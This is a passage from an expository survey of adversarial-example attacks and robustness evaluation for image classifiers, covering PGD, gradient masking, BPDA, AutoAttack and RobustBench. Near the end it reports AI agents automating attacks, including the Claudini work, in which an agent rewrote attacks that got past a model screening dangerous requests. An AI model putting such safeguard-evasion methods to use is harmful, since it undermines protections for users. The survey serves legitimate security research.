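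PGD can also change the loss partway through a run. In one CIFAR-10 example from *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the best single loss lowered robust accuracy to 46.62%, and switching between three losses lowered it to 44.50%.

A common default is to take sign steps on the cross-entropy loss with a fixed step size α of about ε/10. Gowal and colleagues found these settings sub-optimal for every network and dataset they had tested over the previous year. They usually began with the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that uses past gradients to adapt the step for each entry, and they divided the step size by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They recommend tuning the loss, optimiser and step size with a single run per input, then using any remaining computing time for restarts.

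Reporting the settings may not be enough to make a result reproducible. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a robustness-testing library, runs PGD on the same five CIFAR-10 images through three software packages. With ε = 0.1, five steps of 0.02 and no random start, two packages gave a robust accuracy of 0% and the third gave 20%. In a targeted attack with ε = 0.2 and ten steps, two packages caused all five images to be classified as "dog", while the third did so for only one. Five images are too few to rank the packages, but without a random start, three correct implementations of the same attack should have given the same results.

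### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues combined the attack and adversarial training in a single expression:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

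If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the permitted region contains no adversarial example. The classifier makes an error only if some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, and the loss is then at least log 2. PGD cannot establish that the inner maximum is this low, because the highest loss it finds may be below the true maximum.

To train the network, one needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives a simple answer. If δ* is the only perturbation that attains the maximum, then

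$$\nabla_\theta \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The trainer can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the altered input. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. But the networks contain components with kinks, so the loss isn't smooth, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on seeing the loss on PGD examples fall steadily during training.

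### A hundred thousand starts

A local maximum is a point where no small permitted change raises the loss. If the permitted region contained many local maxima with very different loss values, the result of a PGD run would depend mostly on where it started. To check this, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

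For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the region would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

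Many different perturbations were therefore about equally harmful, which would explain why PGD works so reliably. But ten images are a small sample, and agreement between runs can't rule out a higher maximum that all of them missed. The experiment would have had about a 95% chance of finding such a maximum if three in every 100,000 starting points led to it, but only about a 10% chance if one in a million did. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, but argue that methods like PGD would rarely find them.

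### The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. Mądry and colleagues trained it against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3. An ordinarily trained network of the same design correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but 6.4% of digits perturbed with FGSM. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained network. In the last column, the attacker computed the perturbations on a second network, trained the same way from different random weights.

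| Attack on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy, attack computed on the network itself | Accuracy, attack computed on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% | – |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| Targeted PGD | 40 | 1 | 92.7% | – |
| PGD on the margin loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% | 97.0% |

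Accuracy was 3.9 points lower under the strongest attack than in the 40-step run, a difference of 390 of the 10,000 test digits. The two tests used the same network and limit and differed only in computation, with 40 gradients per digit in the 40-step run and up to 2,000 in the strongest attack. So restarts still matter even if the final losses for one image are close together, as in the experiment with 100,000 starts. On a digit near the threshold, a small difference in loss determines whether the attack succeeds.

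For CIFAR-10, the group trained a wide residual network against PGD with seven steps of 2 grey levels each, at ε = 8/255. Their strongest attack took 20 steps of the same size, and they report that other settings lowered accuracy only slightly further.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Steps | Accuracy, attack computed on the network itself | Accuracy, attack computed on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
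| None | – | 87.3% | – |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD | 7 | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| PGD | 20 | 45.8% | – |
| PGD on the margin loss | 30 | 46.8% | 78.7% |

The network is far more robust than an ordinary one of the same design, which scored 3.5% under the 20-step attack. However, its clean accuracy is lower than the ordinary network's 95.2%, and under attack it still misclassifies more than half of the test images at a limit that MNIST networks handle easily. When the attacker computed seven-step PGD examples on the ordinary network and tried them on the robust one, accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as with no attack. A tester who used only examples computed on another network would have concluded that the robust network had hardly any weakness.

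Network size also affected robustness. A CIFAR-10 network with a tenth of the width reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every digit when trained against PGD, although ordinary training gave accurate classifiers of the same size. This may help explain why Kurakin and colleagues got no benefit from training on multi-step attacks on ImageNet in 2016. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

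### Label leaking

Mądry and colleagues also trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, so the training methods can be compared directly at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so this result alone shows that the FGSM test is faulty. Running PGD then shows that the network has no robustness.

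Mądry and colleagues attribute the result to label leaking, in which the network identifies the correct label from the pattern that FGSM adds to the image. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

Their FGSM-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images at 8 grey levels. When they trained and tested a network with a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which doesn't need the true label, it correctly classified 77.3% of clean images and 73.4% of attacked images. Accuracy was also no longer higher on attacked images than on clean ones when they used an iterative attack with the true label. They think this is because many small steps produce more varied patterns, which are harder for a network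 to learn.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss but no higher derivatives. Based on the experiment with 100,000 starts, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They expected such a network to be even safer against attackers who can't compute gradients.

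They invited others to test the claim through a public challenge for each dataset, using a network trained the same way as the one in the paper. They released each network's weights after a few months. The leaderboards in *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017) cover the early attacks, and Gowal and colleagues and Croce and Hein later tested the same networks. Square Attack, in the table, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that reduce the correct class's lead, without computing a gradient.

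| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| Auto-PGD, one run | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |

On CIFAR-10 the conjecture holds up fairly well. Of the 8,714 test images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, at least 4,311 have an adversarial example within the limit, and a single run of 20-step PGD caused errors on 4,010. Years of work on better attacks lowered the original score by about three percentage points.

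On MNIST, a single run of PGD missed much more. The lowest accuracy on the leaderboard is 88.00%, from an attack submitted in August 2021, so at least 1,053 of the digits that the network gets right are vulnerable. A single 100-step run found only 601 of them, and fifty restarts brought the number to 891. Gowal and colleagues then lowered the accuracy to 88.21% with ordinary PGD by tuning only the optimiser, loss and step size, so the attack's weakness was mostly due to its default settings. If "PGD" means a well-tuned attack with many restarts, the conjecture is close to correct for this network, but a single run with the usual settings is clearly not the strongest first-order attack.

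On MNIST, Square Attack found more errors than any of the gradient-based attacks that make up the rest of AutoAttack, the best of which left accuracy at 90.57%. This contradicts Mądry and colleagues' expectation that an attacker without gradients would do worse, though not their conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients. On CIFAR-10, the expectation was right, as Square Attack was much weaker than PGD.

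Mądry and colleagues based the conjecture on the loss values that PGD reaches, so it matters how closely those values correspond to robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) studied this with a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grayscale clothing images. Durgule trained one version of the network normally and two against PGD, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, then recorded every step of a 20-step attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

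Under attack at ε = 0.1, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks rose similarly and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that average loss is not a reliable guide to robustness, but this compares losses at ε = 0.1 with accuracies at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar loss curves are to be expected.

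The gradient directions are better evidence for Durgule's point. Early in the attack, the average cosine similarity between one gradient and the next was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, although the two were about equally robust against attacks at ε = 0.1. A steady gradient is evidently not necessary for robustness. Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks more clearly. This is partly because the share of images with no errors in all 20 steps is the accuracy under one run of PGD.

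Durgule also took the loss levelling off as a sign that 20 steps were enough. This is unsafe because, in Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss under fixed-step PGD can level off well below the loss that Auto-PGD reaches. Durgule attacked the models only with PGD, so the study cannot show how many errors PGD missed.

PGD failed most clearly in these experiments when Mądry and colleagues used ℓ2 perturbations to attack their MNIST network, which they had trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. It found few adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, which is large enough to change what digit a person would see. An attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. The likely cause of PGD's failure is in the first layer, where training had left only three of the 32 filters in use. Each of these filters sets pixels below some threshold to zero, so small changes to a dark pixel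 don't affect the loss, and the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero. In the first version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues presented the PGD result as evidence of considerable resistance to ℓ2 attacks, but in the final version they wrote that PGD had significantly overestimated the network's robustness.

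## Defences that looked robust until they were attacked properly

The thresholds in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network were a by-product of training. Other researchers deliberately added similar components to their defences, usually hoping to remove small perturbations from an image before it reached the network. Both cause gradient masking, in which PGD fails to find harmful perturbations that exist and the tester records a high robust accuracy.

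Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. They traced it to non-differentiable steps, randomness and very deep computations, and found a way around each.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image. Pixels of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD adds α times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it stays at its random starting point. The tester thinks the network has withstood PGD, but it has only withstood random noise. An attacker with ε = 0.031 could still move the pixel from 0.62 to 0.651, which rounds to 0.7, so the rounding would turn a change of 0.031 into one of 0.1.

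Athalye and colleagues get past such a step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence forwards, but when it computes the gradient it replaces the troublesome component g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding changes its input very little, so the attacker can pretend that g(x) = x and use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

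The approximation makes the gradient slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass must still be exact. When the group used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became much weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

Randomness causes a different problem. One ImageNet defence enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. A perturbation computed for one combination may not work for the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws t, a method called expectation over transformation:

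$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The defence's developers considered an attack over a larger set of combinations computationally impossible. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set and left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws instead and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network erred ten times out of ten.

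Very deep computations make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to rebuild the image step by step before classifying it. The gradient through these steps is a product of many factors, and a hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a hundred factors of 1.25 multiply to about 5 × 10⁹. BPDA avoids this problem by treating the rebuilt image as a copy of the original when computing the gradient. An attacker can also search only among images that the rebuilding step leaves unchanged.

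A network can also mask its gradients without any added component if its scores are so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network in which almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing all its scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made PGD far more effective.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. They attacked each defence within the threat model its developers had chosen. The table gives each defence's accuracy in the re-test. Where the developers had also combined a defence with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.

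| Defence | Method | Data | Masked gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel into a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | yes | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects attacks from distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | yes | 5% |
| Input transformations | compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | yes | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units in the network | CIFAR-10 | yes | 0% |
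| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | yes | 0% |
| PixelDefend | rebuilds the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | yes | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | yes | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | trains on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | no | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on images attacked through an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | no | 15% |

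Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. The first attack on Defense-GAN used adversarial images that the generator itself could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have passed on unchanged. This attack failed in practice because the real defence searches for its replacement images imprecisely. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

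The group could not refute the claims made for the two defences based on adversarial training. One of them, cascade adversarial training, is weak, with only 15% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.015, half the limit used for most of the other defences. But its developers had measured this accurately, running a strong attack themselves and reporting 16%.

All nine papers had passed peer review. Their faults were hard to spot partly because checking a defence takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that the re-test team spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them.

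### Thermometer encoding before and after

Thermometer encoding was a response to Goodfellow's argument that networks are fragile because they are too linear. It is meant to break that linearity at the input. A pixel with value x becomes a list of l zeros and ones, where entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000.

PGD can't work directly on the encoded input, so the developers designed their own attack on the encoded values. At ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a network with the encoding kept an accuracy of 50% under this attack. After adversarial training against the same attack, it kept 80%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 45.8% at almost the same ε.

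One of the developers' own results should have made them suspicious. Adversarial images computed on a separate network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, so an attack with no access to the defended network was more effective than their attack with full access.

Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, max(x − k/l, 0), in the backward pass. For a pixel of 0.66, the first six ramps have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, so the gradient at the pixel is the sum of the gradients at the first six entries. The attack uses this gradient to determine which way to move the pixel.

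| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Developers' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The encoding alone gave no measurable protection, with accuracy of 1% even at ε = 0.015. With adversarial training, the defended network kept 30% accuracy, which is real robustness but less than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues think the defended network did worse because the masked gradient weakened the attack its developers used in training, as well as the one they used in testing.

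BPDA with a ramp is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after studying the finished defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation, because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defences. They write that an evaluation without one is "of very limited utility".

### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues also list simple checks that can show when an attack isn't working. Most compare two results where we know in advance which should be higher.

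| What should hold | Reason |
|---|---|
| Success never falls as ε grows | Every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one |
| Success reaches 100% at a very large ε | The attacker can turn the input into a genuine example of another class |
| White-box attacks do at least as well as black-box ones | An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can |
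| Many steps do better than one | An iterative attack that loses to FGSM is probably stuck or has a bad step size |
| Doubling the number of steps no longer helps | An attacker who can compute 100 gradients can usually compute 1,000 |
| Random points find no errors that the gradient attack missed | Random search ignores everything the gradient could reveal |

For images with pixels between 0 and 1, ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞ is very large, because an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace any image with any other. For ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the median distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class is below 9, so no defence can be robust beyond that distance for most digits.

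The number of steps an attack needs to converge varies widely. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. One published white-box attack took a million steps. PGD with a fixed step size can level off too early, so it can pass a convergence check without having converged.

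Comparing attacks image by image is better than comparing their averages, because a black-box attack with a lower overall success rate may still break some images that the white-box attack missed. Those images are worth examining, since they may have something in common that explains why the white-box attack failed.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could pass every check on their list and that a good one can fail. One MNIST network tested by Croce and Hein fails the check that white-box attacks should do better than black-box ones. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut its accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient attack left it at 94.88%. But the network's robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%, so the gradient attack overstated it by at most 1.56 percentage points. A failed check means that the evaluator should improve the attack before relying on the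 score.

### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian's developers claimed 98% robustness for the defence, which was published in 2023 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences. Carlini (2023) chose to attack it in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, partly because it was "obviously insecure" from the published results.

Those results failed the checks on ε. On MNIST, Auto-PGD succeeded about 20% of the time at ε = 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at ε = 1. No attack reached 30% even at ε = 2, twice the full range of pixel values. At that ε, an attacker can replace a 3 with a 7, so a working attack would succeed every time. The developers also reported that attackers who could replace the central 90% of an image succeeded less than 15% of the time. That would require the network to classify images almost entirely by the pixels near their borders.

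The defence depends on three secrets. A mask M selects some pixels, a pattern Z overwrites them, and a permutation P shuffles the class labels. The defender trains the network f to give the right label y for an ordinary image and the shuffled label P(y) for an image with the pattern added. To classify an image, the defender adds the pattern, runs the network and reverses the shuffle. An attacker may have the network and query the defended version, but doesn't know M, Z or P.

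Earlier guidelines by Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to use secret information if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. The developers of AI-Guardian had not tried to extract its secrets, and Carlini later recovered them one at a time.

1. To find the mask, send the defended classifier a black image, then 784 images with one lit pixel each. If lighting a pixel leaves the output unchanged, the pattern must cover that pixel.
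2. To find the permutation, run ten steps of PGD on the open network for every pair of classes, looking for one perturbation that moves many images from the first class to the second. The network has learned to switch from y to P(y) when part of the image changes, so this is the easiest switch to cause.
3. To find the pattern, start with a guess and adjust it by gradient descent until the open network, with the guess added, gives the same outputs as the defended classifier. The queries from the first stage provide enough data.

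An attacker who knows the secrets can run PGD on the complete defence. Carlini trained 100 networks with different secrets and recovered them perfectly every time. On the developers' own networks, at ε = 0.25, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 92% of images and cut accuracy to 0%. The developers accepted that the attack works.

### AutoAttack

Checks like these help only if the tester is willing to act on them. Croce and Hein wanted a strong test that needed no tuning, so that researchers could hold every new defence to the same minimum standard. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

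1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss makes one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss makes a run of 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again with nine target classes. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat and uses that approximation to decide where to move. It succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε.
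4. Square Attack makes random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the classifier.

An image that survives has been through 1,900 gradient steps as well as the random search.

In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks whether to halve its step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The checks become more frequent so that the attack can first explore the permitted region and then refine the best point it has found. Each update combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

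The DLR loss deals with networks whose scores are too far apart. Let z_y be the score of the correct class, r the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

Suppose the scores are 10, 7 and 2, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −3/8 = −0.375, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.05. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its predictions stay the same, but the cross-entropy loss falls to roughly e⁻³⁰⁰. In single precision this rounds to zero, and the gradient disappears too. The DLR loss is still −0.375 because the factor of 100 cancels out. The DLR loss becomes positive only when the classifier makes an error.

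The targeted version replaces r with z_t, the score of the target class, and replaces the third-highest score in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without the second change, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign whenever the target was the third-highest class, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The remaining network scored 0.03 points higher than published, and its developers had used a test with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also ran a version of AutoAttack adapted for randomness on nine evaluations of randomised defences. All nine scores fell, seven of them by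 more than 10 points.

The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks, labelled with their developers' surnames. The limit is 0.031 for Xiao's network and 8/255 for the others.

| Network | Clean | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
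| Xiao | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The gradient attacks all gave similar results on Carmon's network, which its developers trained adversarially with extra data, but their results differed on each of the other four networks. On Pang's network, changing the attack's loss reduced the measured robust accuracy from 89.48% to zero. On Xiao's network, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack did best. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best one, but it still failed on more than a tenth of the images on Xiao's network.

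The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. Wang and Zhang's network had a published score well above the 47.04% that Mądry's 2017 network had at the time, but under AutoAttack it scored 26.93% and Mądry's scored 44.04%. A researcher who chose between them by their published scores would have built on the less robust method.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. It set the ℓ∞ perturbation limits at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, with a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' reported results. If anyone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the leaderboard shows the lower score as well.

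They accept a classifier only if AutoAttack is likely to measure it properly, which leads to three restrictions.

- The gradient with respect to the input must generally not be zero. Otherwise the test would depend on gradient-free attacks, which tend to be weaker, or on a BPDA approximation that someone has to design for that defence.
- The classifier must give the same output every time it receives the same input. With randomness, gradients become noisy, and even the meaning of robust accuracy changes because the same image can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
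- The classifier must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

The leaderboard's rules would exclude most of the defences that were broken in 2018. Croce and colleagues admit that this could bias the leaderboard, since randomness can improve robustness, but they prefer reliable scores for fewer methods.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a classifier that meets the rules. The first known case was Xiao's network, which had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with Square Attack improving on the gradient attacks by more than 10 points. Because of that gap, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by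 more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. The warning automates the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks from the 2019 checklist.

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. The top score in an early version of the leaderboard, from 2021, was 66.56%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench scored 42.66%. Robust networks have also become more accurate on clean images, but *VanillaBench* found that they are still substantially less accurate than ordinary networks.

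*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 0% robust accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy. The best networks now fail on about a quarter of the images, so there has been real progress since 2013. But the perturbation limit at which they fail hardly affects human recognition, and Salvatore and colleagues judge these networks to be nowhere near as robust as human vision.

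MeanSparse (2024), the second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry, is a more recent example of a defence whose score later fell. It adds a component to a network that has already been through adversarial training. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that combined Auto-PGD with BPDA, to get around the added component, lowered this to 73.10%. The CIFAR-100 score also fell, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

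| Leaderboard | Top-ranked network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, Auto-PGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Both times the apparent gain was about two points, and the adaptive attack removed all of it. This correction is small compared with the one for thermometer encoding, because the underlying networks are robust, but it was large enough to decide first place.

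Some new defences are published without even the standard test. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) limit how strongly a network can amplify small input changes, then classify each image by its distance to a set of typical examples. On MNIST at ε = 0.20, their classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD, while nearly all comparable networks without the constraint collapsed. They cite Croce and Hein's re-test and call their own result empirical. Their experiments use FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for small perturbations by gradient descent. All three would work less well if the gradient were uninformative, so testing with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would make the 52.9% much easier to trust.

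### AI agents that write the attacks

Someone still has to design a separate attack for each defence that breaks RobustBench's rules. Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian was also an experiment in delegating part of that work to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from Carlini's ideas and instructions. Carlini thought writing the code by hand would have been faster. GPT-4 handled routine code almost without error but made mistakes in the complicated parts, and it never responded to an unclear instruction with a clarifying question.

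In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break defences without human help. They narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software. The remaining 46 papers provided 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from an online course in evaluating robustness, which cover ideas from the same literature in readable code.

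For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It can write and run programs and make unlimited attempts. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of clean accuracy. This threshold is rough. The accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, whose developers made no false claim, falls from 87.14% on clean images to 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken by only about half a point. A defence with a published robust accuracy of 80% and a true one of 50% would also count as unbroken.

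The agent works in four stages, so we can see where it fails. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22 of them. FGSM worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Half of the failures therefore came at the first stage, before the agent could test robustness. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

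The later failures were more like those of human testers. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless for finding errors. When masking made the multi-step attack fail, the agent never worked out how to fix it.

The simplified defences were much easier to break than the research ones. A summary of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that, in the version published at the ICML conference in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences and 13% of the research ones. The more advanced Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. Judged on the simplified defences alone, the two models would have seemed about equally capable. The best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

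These results are now old. The newest model in the project's public record of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and agents have since become much better at the programming that caused half of that model's failures. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Code rewrite existing programs for attacking language models, rather than image classifiers, and test its own changes. The new attacks succeeded up to 40% of the time against one model designed to screen out dangerous requests, compared with at most 10% for attacks designed by people.

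## Attack success rate and the baseline it is compared with

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. At those rates, it would classify 873 of 1,000 images correctly without the attack and 458 under it. The attack would therefore add 415 errors to the 127 the network makes on clean images. These counts could give three different "attack success rates".

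| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 542 errors out of 1,000 images | 54.2% |
| Share of originally correct images that the attack flips | 415 out of 873 | 47.5% |
| Rise in error | 54.2% minus 12.7% | 41.5 points |

"Attack success rate" (ASR) usually means the flipped share, which is 47.5% here. The highest and lowest figures differ by 12.7 points, which equals the network's clean error rate.

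### Three formulas

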